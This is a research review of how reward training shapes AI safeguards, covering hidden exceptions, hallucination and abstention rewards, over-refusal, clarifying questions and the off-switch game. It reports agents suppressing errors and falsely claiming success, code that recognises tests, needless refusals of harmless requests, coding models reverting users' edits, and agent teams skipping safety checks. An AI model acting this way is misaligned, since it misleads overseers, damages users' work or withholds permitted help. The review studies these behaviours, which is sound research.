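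*ParanoiaEval* also suggests that models extend thorough self-checking beyond the point where it is useful, though it does not test this. Most plausibly, other parts of training teach models to be thorough, and outcome reward then does little to reduce the excess. To confirm this, researchers would have to measure over-defense in one model after each stage of post-training.

When the fact was present, 92.7 percent of the runs with unnecessary defensive work still passed their tests, but experienced developers rated those runs 1.27 points lower on a five-point scale than runs without it. They would have accepted 38 percent of the results unchanged, compared with 78 percent for runs without the extra work.

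### Code that hides its own failures

Agents also put safeguards into the programs they write. An exception is an error signal that stops a program unless the code catches it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) complained on X that reinforcement learning had left language models "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case," and asked for better rewards when exceptions occur. He illustrated this with a parody of a function that divides two numbers.

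A more ordinary example is a function that looks up how many units of an item a warehouse has:

```python
def units_in_stock(item):
    try:
        return database.count(item)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the lookup fails for any reason, the function returns 0. Suppose the lookup fails in 4 percent of training rollouts, perhaps because the agent misspelled a table name. Without the "try" and the last two lines, the program stops and the rollout fails. With them, the program continues, and perhaps a quarter of those rollouts pass anyway, because the tests never use the count or because 0 happens to be right. Catching the error therefore raises the pass rate by 1 percentage point for a premium of a few tokens, which makes it good insurance for the score under the break-even rule.

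The result is worse for the warehouse. If the database connection drops overnight, the ordering program gets a count of 0 for every item and may reorder the entire stock. Without the handler, the program would stop with an error message that someone could act on in the morning.

The developer could reverse the incentive by adding a test that disconnects the database and requires the function to report an error. In this example, the handler would lower the average score once a little over 1 percent of tasks included such a test.

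Catching exceptions is fine as long as the user finds out what failed. For example, a backup program that can't read one file should usually record the problem, copy the remaining files and list the failures at the end.

### Protecting the score and protecting the user

A safeguard can protect the score, the user, both or neither:

| | Raises the score | Does not raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps the user** | A test that finds a fault the grader would also find | A check for a security flaw that the grader's tests miss |
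| **Does not help the user** | Catching an error and returning 0 | A third run of a test that has passed twice |

Outcome reward should reinforce the behaviors in the left column, including the harmful one, which at its extreme means writing code to recognize the tests themselves. The behaviors in the right column should drift if they don't affect the score and decline if they lower it, for example through a time penalty. The security check is the worrying case because its loss would not show up in training results. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of code-repair agents on security-focused tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the tests passed despite a security problem.

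Safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production system for language model agents with an automatic audit that counted only checks marked "fail". Checks that crashed were marked "error", so the audit reported no problems. In the same system, 67 other checks ran no code for months and passed every time. The developers discovered this only when they deliberately broke something to test a new check, and the check still passed.

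### How strong is the case against reinforcement learning?

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) provides the best available measurement of silent error handling. Parris scanned 955 code files attributed to AI agents and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages, using a scanner based on fixed rules, not a language model. It found 0.435 serious problems per file in the AI code and 0.242 in the human code. The AI code had 263 problems with exception handling, such as catching errors too broadly, while the human code had 185. However, the AI code had fewer unsupervised background tasks, with 80 compared to 96 in the human code.

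Parris proposes that training on human feedback causes the difference, because raters punish a crash more than a quietly wrong result. Karpathy blames reinforcement learning more generally. Both explanations fit the incentive in the warehouse example, but neither author tested them. Parris matched files by language and size but not by type of software, and AI agents may work more often on programs where broad error handling is common. The scanner also flags patterns that are sometimes appropriate. Models could have learned the habit from tutorials and beginners' code in pretraining, or from users who ask for "robust" programs.

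In an earlier study, *From Misuse to Mastery* (2023), ChatGPT wrote code for 92 Java tasks in which exceptions could occur, and the code handled them incompletely in 81. ChatGPT had already been trained on human feedback, so such training evidently did not guarantee that a model would catch everything. The later complaints coincide with the spread of reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, but much else about the models changed in those years. Parris calls for a direct comparison of a base model with its post-trained version on the same coding tasks. An even better experiment would be to train copies of one model with and without tests that require errors to surface, then count the handlers in their code.

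User reports show that the problem occurs but not how often, because people file them when something goes wrong. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 issues filed about AI coding tools. Agents that could not complete a task often suppressed errors or claimed success without support, instead of stopping.

Agents also hide failures in their own answers. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents whose tools sometimes returned plausible but wrong data. Even when warned that a result was suspect, the agents tended to answer with a number, and they were wrong 70.1 percent of the time. A short prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer cut that rate to 18.2 percent.

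## Caution: when models learn to say they do not know

Abstention, or declining to answer, is a safeguard. An agent skips it when it invents a figure instead of answering "cannot be determined". Abstaining gives up the chance of a correct guess, and whether training makes that worthwhile depends on how it scores wrong answers.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −k. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, the model can expect p − (1 − p)k from giving it. This is above zero only if

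p > k/(1 + k)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 percent. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know." For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random is right about once in 365 tries.

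### Exams that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a general explanation of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with confidence. The errors begin in pretraining. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a base model cannot work out the ones it has not seen. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

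Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But Kalai and colleagues prove that if a grader gives credit only for correct answers, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined grade this way. Developers use such benchmarks to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to keep models that guess and the methods that produce them.

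The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the problem with four leading models and 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered first normally and then with a consistency check, in which it produced two answers and abstained if it judged them inconsistent.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
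|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than correct ones from every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. If each wrong answer lost a point, the check would improve all four models' scores.

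These models date from 2025, but later models still guess. The website Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, set a record of 57 percent accuracy on a knowledge test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten.

The argument shows that benchmarks encourage guessing, but not how much of the guessing they cause. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions even though its developer faced the same benchmarks, so other parts of training must also affect how often a model guesses.

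There is also some doubt about the proposed remedy of stating the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust. The four leading models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Smaller models may hardly respond to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction, raising the stated threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than a percentage point. The models barely used the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was correct. A high abstention rate can therefore result from the prompt's wording rather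 than the penalty for wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that users rarely state a threshold. A model needs a sensible default, which has to come from training.

### When every training problem has an answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, directly measured how reward training affects abstention. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. In the standard version, every problem had an answer, so this reply always scored zero.

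Refusals then became rarer in all four models. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 percent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent afterward.

To reverse this, Shi and colleagues replaced some training problems with unanswerable versions. One original problem describes a list of consecutive whole numbers beginning with 1. Someone erases a number, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the model has to find the erased number, which is 7. The unanswerable version doesn't say that the list begins with 1, so many answers fit. A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

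On the unanswerable problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. Replacing 10 percent of the training problems changed the refusal rates on two sets of unanswerable questions as follows:

| Model | Word problems, standard | Word problems, 10% mix | Factual questions, standard | Factual questions, 10% mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
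| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Average accuracy on five sets of answerable mathematics problems fell by 2 to 4 points.

This experiment comes close to testing hazard frequency directly, because the researchers varied the share of unanswerable problems and kept the reward rule the same. Qwen2.5-7B refused less than 20 percent of unanswerable questions when the share was 0 or 1 percent, about 80 percent when it was 10 percent, and about 95 percent when it was 30 or 50 percent. The small mathematics model did not refuse reliably until the share reached 30 percent. Large shares also made the models worse at answerable problems. With a 50 percent share, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on them fell from about 55 to 45 percent.

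Under the reward rule, refusing earns more than answering when the chance that a problem is unanswerable exceeds the chance that the model's answer is correct. A model that solves 70 percent of answerable problems but cannot tell them from unanswerable ones should therefore refuse only if more than 41 percent of all problems are unanswerable. The larger models learned to refuse when only 10 percent were unanswerable, and they lost little accuracy, so they must have used conditional checking, recognizing many of the unanswerable problems.

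A model that could recognize the questions it should refuse would also gain by refusing them when they made up 1 percent of the total. That share probably had little effect because successful refusals were too rare for training to reinforce them.

It is less clear how far the repair carries over to other kinds of question. After training only on mathematics, the models refused most of the factual questions in the table, such as "where are all aliens located?" Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all the factual questions were unanswerable, so a model that refused every factual question would have had a perfect score.

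Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) later tried a similar remedy in *To Answer or to Abstain*, training a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With no unanswerable questions in training, the model refused 0.5 percent of ordinary test questions and got 47.2 percent right. When 30 percent of the training questions were unanswerable, it refused 52.2 percent and got 30.5 percent right.

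When the model imitated 5,000 example searches before training with the reward, it refused only 1.8 percent of test questions, even with the same 30 percent share of unanswerable questions. The imitation stage probably left almost no refusals for the reward to reinforce. The right share of unanswerable questions therefore depends on the model's initial behavior as well as on the hazard.

### Paying for "I don't know"

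Developers can also reward abstention directly. If abstaining scores a instead of zero, answering pays only if

p > (a + k)/(1 + k)

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied this payment while training two models with GRPO on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the threshold was (1 + a)/2. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite (2 billion parameters) answered 46.8 percent of the questions correctly and Qwen (4 billion) answered 67.5 percent correctly. After training, the results were:

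| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct | Granite: abstained | Qwen: correct | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Granite began to abstain heavily once the threshold rose above its original accuracy, at which point answering every question would score less than refusing them all. Qwen's original accuracy was above even the highest threshold, so answering every question would still have scored more. It learned to abstain selectively, and at a reward of 0.3 it got only 10.3 percent of the questions wrong.

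Granite probably did not maximize its reward by refusing every question. When the reward for abstaining was zero, it answered 21 percent of the questions and got about 71 percent of those right. Doing the same when the reward for abstaining was 0.3 would have given it an average reward of about 0.33, slightly more than the 0.30 it got by refusing everything. The test had only about 100 questions, so this difference could be noise.

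Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, provide stronger evidence that training can overshoot. In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a penalty for errors made the model refuse questions that it could still solve, within ten training steps. Their explanation is as follows:

1. The model starts by answering nearly everything, and the penalty makes this a losing policy on average.
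2. Training makes answering less likely. The model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, so it also falls on questions that the model usually gets right.
3. If s is the probability of answering, the average update is proportional to s(1 − s). Once s is close to zero, the model gets almost no signal that answering some questions would pay.
4. The usual penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model shrinks by the same factor, so it does not pull the model back.

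On the reward curve, the damage looks like improvement. If a model is right half the time and scores 1 point for a correct answer, −3 for an error and zero for not answering, then answering everything scores an average of −1. The average climbs to zero as the model stops answering. Che and colleagues predict that a model can eventually start answering again, and a seven-billion-parameter model did so late in training in one run.

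GRPO also changes how confident a model must be for training to favor answering, once answers are rare. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains seven abstentions and one answer. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. Training then favors answering whenever the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right, although with a penalty of 9 the threshold should be 90 percent.

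Too little abstention at the start causes the opposite problem, in which reward training alone fails to teach the model to abstain. Granite abstained on only 0.03 percent of open-ended mathematics problems before training, and reward training alone did not increase this. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30 percent of the answers. After reward training with a score of −0.5 for abstaining, it abstained on 39 percent of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54 to 26 percent and correct ones from 46 to 35 percent.

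### Average reward or bet-hedging?

Che and colleagues use only ordinary expected reward to explain why a model comes to refuse everything. The model moves toward refusal because answering everything scores less on average, and it stays there because the updates become tiny. Refusing everything earns the same score every time, so the model may look like a bet-hedger, giving up average reward for steadier results, but their explanation does not require that trade-off.

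Jha and colleagues' results fit this account. When the reward for refusing was 0.3, the difference in score between right and wrong answers was the same for both models, but only the model whose average score from answering was below 0.3 stopped answering altogether. Average reward also explains the effect of unanswerable problems, since including them raises the average reward for refusing.

Many models err in the other direction, answering when they should abstain. With a stated threshold of 75 percent, all 12 models that Moon tested scored below zero on a scale where abstaining scores zero. Their average score was lower and their scores varied more than if they had always abstained, which is the reverse of bet-hedging. None of these experiments showed that training favors abstention as a hedge. To show that, researchers would have to make the scores for answering more variable without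 changing their average, and then find that models abstained more.

### Payments that adapt

A single payment for abstaining is too high for some questions and too low for others. Zhang, Fan and colleagues therefore set a different payment for each question. They first estimate p, the model's chance of answering the question correctly, from an earlier version that never abstains. The basic payment is then

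1 − p^γ

where a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that the researchers call "courage". With γ at 0.2, abstaining pays 0.45 on a question that the model gets right 5 percent of the time and 0.13 on one that it gets right half the time. By this rule, answering pays if p is above about 25 percent.

The method also adjusts the reward for refusing according to how often the model refuses. If the estimates imply that the model should refuse 20 percent of a batch of questions but it refuses 60 percent, the reward falls from 0.13 to about −0.44, which makes refusing worse than giving a wrong answer. If the model refuses too rarely, the reward rises. A model that refuses every question receives −1 for each, which removes the incentive behind the collapse.

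A similar effect in biology is negative frequency dependence, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. Like diversified bet-hedging, it can preserve a mixture of behaviors, but without any benefit from steadier payoffs.

For the search agents that had first imitated example searches, the results were:

| Payment for abstaining | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
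| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

The adaptive reward for refusing produced about as many wrong answers as a fixed reward of 0.2, but four percentage points more correct ones. It made a much larger difference to agents that started without example searches. A fixed reward of 0.05 made these agents refuse 99.9 percent of questions, probably because their early searches succeeded so rarely that refusing earned more reward. They then had no chance to learn to search. With the adaptive reward, they answered 45.9 percent of questions correctly and refused 24.6 percent.

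The adaptive method requires an extra pass over the training questions to estimate p. The researchers tested it on only one model and one type of task, and γ still needs tuning.

### Scoring confidence instead of silence

Another approach is to make the model answer every question during training and also report its confidence. Che and colleagues propose scoring a reported confidence c by the Brier rule:

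score = 1 − (y − c)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected score is highest when c equals p, the true chance of being right. If a model is right 30 percent of the time, it averages 0.79 by reporting 0.3, 0.70 by reporting zero and 0.30 by reporting 1. On its own, this rule would give full marks for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, so training also has to reward correct answers.

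The developer applies the threshold only after training, by withholding answers whose reported confidence is too low. The model never stops answering in training, so it keeps receiving information about which questions it can solve. In Che and colleagues' experiments this raised the share of questions answered, accuracy and calibration together. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, its answers are right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence.)

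A threshold outside the model depends on the quality of the confidence estimates, which may not carry over to new questions. Moon tried a related method that used each model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, correcting these estimates with one set of trivia questions and applying them to another. At a threshold of 75 percent, this method did worse than telling the models that they could abstain.

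An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, train a model to label its answers "sure" or "unsure" rather than rate its confidence on a numerical scale. The model answers each training question ten times and labels each answer. It earns a reward for "sure" if at least five of the ten answers have the same meaning as that one, and for "unsure" otherwise. A separate reward for correctness discourages it from repeating the same wrong answer.

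An and Xu compared this with R-Tuning, a supervised method that teaches a model to abstain on questions it originally got wrong. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of questions and tested it on three others. Abstentions count as misses in these accuracy figures:

| Test questions | Before training | R-Tuning | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 68.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% |
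| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% | 14.6% | 52.4% |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 37.1% | 10.8% | 21.7% |

The supervised method made the model far too cautious on unfamiliar kinds of question. The confidence reward did much less damage, but the model still lost 15 points on the web searches. This is another reason to check for refusals of answerable questions before concluding that abstention has carried over successfully.

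### Refusing harmless requests

The same trade-off arises when a model refuses because a request might be dangerous. Suppose helping with a harmless request scores 1, helping with a harmful one scores −k and refusing scores 0. Refusing pays if the chance of harm is above

1/(1 + k)

If k is 99, the model should refuse any request with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful. This may be reasonable for instructions that could cause many deaths. But if training applies the same penalty to every request that merely sounds alarming, the model will also refuse someone who asks how to kill a stuck program on a server.

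Developers can reduce over-refusal by training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and scoring refusals of them as failures. If the model relied only on the word "kill", training would need more than 99 harmless requests for every harmful one. Far fewer should be enough if the model learns to use the rest of the sentence, because the chance of harm is then close to zero for the server question and still high for a real threat. As with unanswerable mathematics problems, the extra examples help mainly by rewarding the model for learning the difference.

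A partial answer may be better than either helping fully or refusing. Suppose general information without dangerous details scores 0.6 if the request is harmless and −5 if the request is harmful. At a 5 percent chance of harm, full help averages −4, refusing scores zero and the partial answer averages +0.32. But if the grader recognizes only full help and refusal, training will not favor partial answers.

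## Deference: when models learn to ask, wait or yield

A model that defers lets a person settle a question that an abstaining model would leave unanswered. It may ask what the person meant, wait for approval before acting, or leave the person's own work alone. Deferring usually lowers the task score, because a question uses up a turn or ends the attempt. The person often benefits, but the score may never reflect what they lose when the model guesses wrong.

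Suppose a user tells an agent to "delete the old reports," which could mean the reports from past years or the ones in an outdated format. The agent can act on the likelier meaning, with probability q of being wrong. A correct result scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. Asking lowers the score by 0.05, and the user's answer always settles the matter. Whether asking pays depends on what the grader knows and whether anyone answers:

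| Training setup | Score for guessing | Score for asking | Asking pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader knows what the user meant | 1 − q | 0.95 | 5% |
| Grader notices one misreading in ten | 1 − 0.1q | 0.95 | 50% |
| Grader accepts either meaning | 1 | 0.95 | Never |
| Nobody answers, so a question ends the attempt | 1 − q | 0 | Never |

The user's threshold for being asked might be different. If answering takes 30 seconds and the wrong deletion wastes an hour, the user would want to be asked whenever q is above about 0.8 percent. Between 0.8 and 5 percent, even grading based on what the user meant discourages a question the user would welcome, because the score caps the loss from a wrong deletion.

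Many training tasks also give a model little to ask about. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* that the prompts in existing datasets are deliberately precise and self-contained. The chance of misreading such a prompt is close to zero, so training favors going ahead without asking.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that an agent can have a reason to defer even if nobody rewards deference as such. In their model, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The game has three steps:

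1. The robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is.
2. The robot acts at once, which yields U, switches itself off, which yields 0, or proposes the action and waits.
3. If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

Suppose the robot believes there is an 80 percent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once averages 4 and switching off yields 0. Waiting averages 8, because the human allows the action when it helps and stops it when it harms. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

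Δ = min(P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0])

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Here they are 8 and 4, so the gain is 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either beneficial or harmful.

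The argument works only if the human's choice depends on U. Lightning might also switch the robot off, but it is equally likely to do so whether the robot's plan is good or bad, so the robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to it.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the human chooses wrongly with the same probability whether the action is good or bad. How many mistakes the robot should tolerate depends on how sure it is that the action is good:

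| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the human never errs | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, and waiting makes things worse if there is any chance that the human is mistaken. Sometimes the robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot that is certain and wrong also has no reason to wait, even though that is when people most need to stop it.

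Earlier work on the off-switch game modeled a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) describes a known weakness: a robot that is too certain of what a person wants has less incentive to defer if it knows the person is irrational.

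In the game, the robot's goal is to benefit the human, but post-training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly. A model therefore has this reason to defer only to the extent that its reward reflects what the user wants.

### Better information or steadier results

Waiting in the off-switch game raises the average payoff, so it is insurance. The same reasoning applies to asking questions. The value of asking is the expected payoff of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected payoff of the best action now. Ordinary expected reward favors asking if this value exceeds the premium.

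Waiting can make results steadier too. In the first example, the standard deviation of the payoff is 12 if the robot acts at once and 4 if it waits. If waiting also reduced the payoff by 5, its average would fall to 3, below the 4 for acting at once, but its results would still vary less. Ordinary reward training would then favor acting at once, and only something like bet-hedging could favor waiting.

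The two reasons can conflict. If the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20, a robot that cannot consult anyone should switch itself off, which always yields 0. Waiting for the human yields 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. It is never worse than switching off and averages 5, but its variance is higher. A strong enough penalty on variance would make the robot switch itself off instead of waiting.

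An experimenter could separate the reasons for asking by making a simulated user's answers random. A model that asks to get information should then stop asking. To test for steadiness, the experimenter would need to make payoffs vary more while keeping their average the same, as in the test for abstention. The training experiments described below include neither test, and expected reward is enough to explain their results.

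### Training models to ask

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, gave questions an explicit price. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on trivia questions such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. A second language model played the user and knew which meaning was intended. The reward was

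accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the answer)

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Asking therefore pays if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. The prompt stated both prices, and the model could ask at most one question.

For each trivia question and pair of penalties, the researchers sampled many conversations and found which sequence of actions had the highest average score across the question's possible meanings. They then fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Picking the highest-scoring conversation regardless of sequence would have reinforced lucky guesses.

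The trained model asked less as questions became more expensive. Two larger models that received the prices only in a prompt adjusted less, or in the wrong direction:

| Price of a question (α) | Trained model | Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 24% | 34% |
| 2 | 43% | 34% | 30% |
| 20 | 18% | 50% | 22% |

The trained model also responded sensibly to premiums it had not seen in training. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to adjust its deference according to the premium, at least when the prompt states the premium and the grader knows what the user meant.

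These conditions may not be enough if the model rarely asks to begin with. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer questions about financial tables. A typical ambiguous question asks for a company's operating loss without saying which year. The simulated user knew the year, and a properly formed clarifying question carried no penalty, but after an initial stage of imitation, the model never asked anything.

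Li and colleagues tried two additional rewards. One was a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, with an equal penalty for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. The other measured how much the user's reply raised the probability that a frozen copy of the model gave to the correct answer. The results, with answer quality on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Reward | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer quality |
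|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Plus usefulness of the reply | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Plus bonus for asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Plus both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Answers improved as the model asked more, so asking probably would have earned more reward under the plain reward too. The most likely reason the model learned so little from the plain reward is that it asked few questions for training to reinforce. Without the bonus, its questions were also about twice as likely to fail, often because it asked a question and then answered it itself without waiting for the user.

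The drawbacks of the bonus are that someone must label each training query as ambiguous or clear, and that it made the model ask for clarification on roughly a quarter of the clear ones. Only about 16 percent of queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so well over half of the model's questions were probably unnecessary. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, but the difference between 8.7 and 76.3 percent is so large that it is unlikely to be chance.

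### The user's effort

A simulated user can also represent the burden of answering questions. Sun and colleagues made precise software and research tasks vague, then let a 36-billion-parameter agent consult a simulated user who had the original version. Easy questions, which the original version answered, carried no penalty. The researchers subtracted 0.1 from the agent's reward for a question that the user could not answer and 0.5 for one that would make the user do extra work, such as reading code. An agent that asked only easy questions received a bonus of 0.05. The simulated users also had preferences, such as being asked questions only at the beginning, and a further reward depended on following them.

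In one task, the agent had to find the functions in a software project that needed changing:

| Training | Task score | Sessions with little user effort | Sessions following preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Task, effort and preference rewards | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

A session does not count as low-effort if the agent got a vague task wrong without asking, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake. Training on the task reward alone made the agent much better at the task but no easier to work with. Adding the other rewards changed the task score by only half a point, so a developer who looked only at that score would see no reason to include them.

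Better questions can also reduce the user's effort. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to prefer questions that were relevant to a software task and that users could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training. They hid between 1 and 15 details from each of a set of detailed photograph descriptions, then rewarded an eight-billion-parameter model for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised recovery from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. When it could not ask any, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guesses.

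In one study, 76 people each tried to reproduce a photograph by describing it to an image generator and answering the model's questions. Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per round with the trained model, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and their images were closer to the originals. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, but rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534.

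The training improved the model's questions but not its judgment of when to stop asking. In tests with simulated users, the model asked too few questions when it could decide when to stop, and the average share of details it recovered fell by 7 to 13 points. During training, it had to keep asking until it had used its allotted questions or the user lost patience, so it never had to choose between asking and finishing. Training with users who might stop answering did not help either. When tested with such users, the model trained with them recovered 65.9 percent of details, compared with 69.1 percent for the model trained only with patient users.

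Models also have to notice that something is missing. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 97 percent of trials, which raised its score by 32 points, to 42, still far below its score of 100 on the original tasks. Missing information may be a clearer cue to ask than a vague phrase such as "the file", which could be harder to handle because agents often made a confident but wrong assumption about its meaning.

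### Leaving the user's work alone

Developers have also used simulated users to train deference in commercial products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore had a "user model" make conflicting edits during GPT-5.3-Codex's reinforcement learning rollouts, and rewarded the coding model when it did not revert them.

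This changes two terms in the break-even rule. The simulated user makes the hazard common in training, and the extra reward makes the score reflect a loss that tests of the finished code might miss. If another person's edit keeps the code from passing those tests, an ordinary grader could even reward the model for removing it.

The model is rewarded for leaving the edits in place whether or not it asks about them, so it could earn the reward by working around an edit without telling the user. OpenAI added a separate instruction to its command-line tool to make the model clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding.

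### Teams that leave checking to others

An agent may also yield to other agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in this task if missed. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders.

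The teams' programs generally caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, but 1 to 5 points for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So neither a model's behavior alone nor its behavior in a team on another task reliably predicted how safely a team of its copies would act.

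Srinivasan and colleagues had another model check the transcripts for three safeguards: testing the complete program, discovering harmful results and trying to fix them. On the sepsis task, teams did all three less often than single agents. Averaged over models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams, and the gap fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for the three behaviors. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, though a statistical adjustment cannot prove it. The evidence was weaker for the news task.

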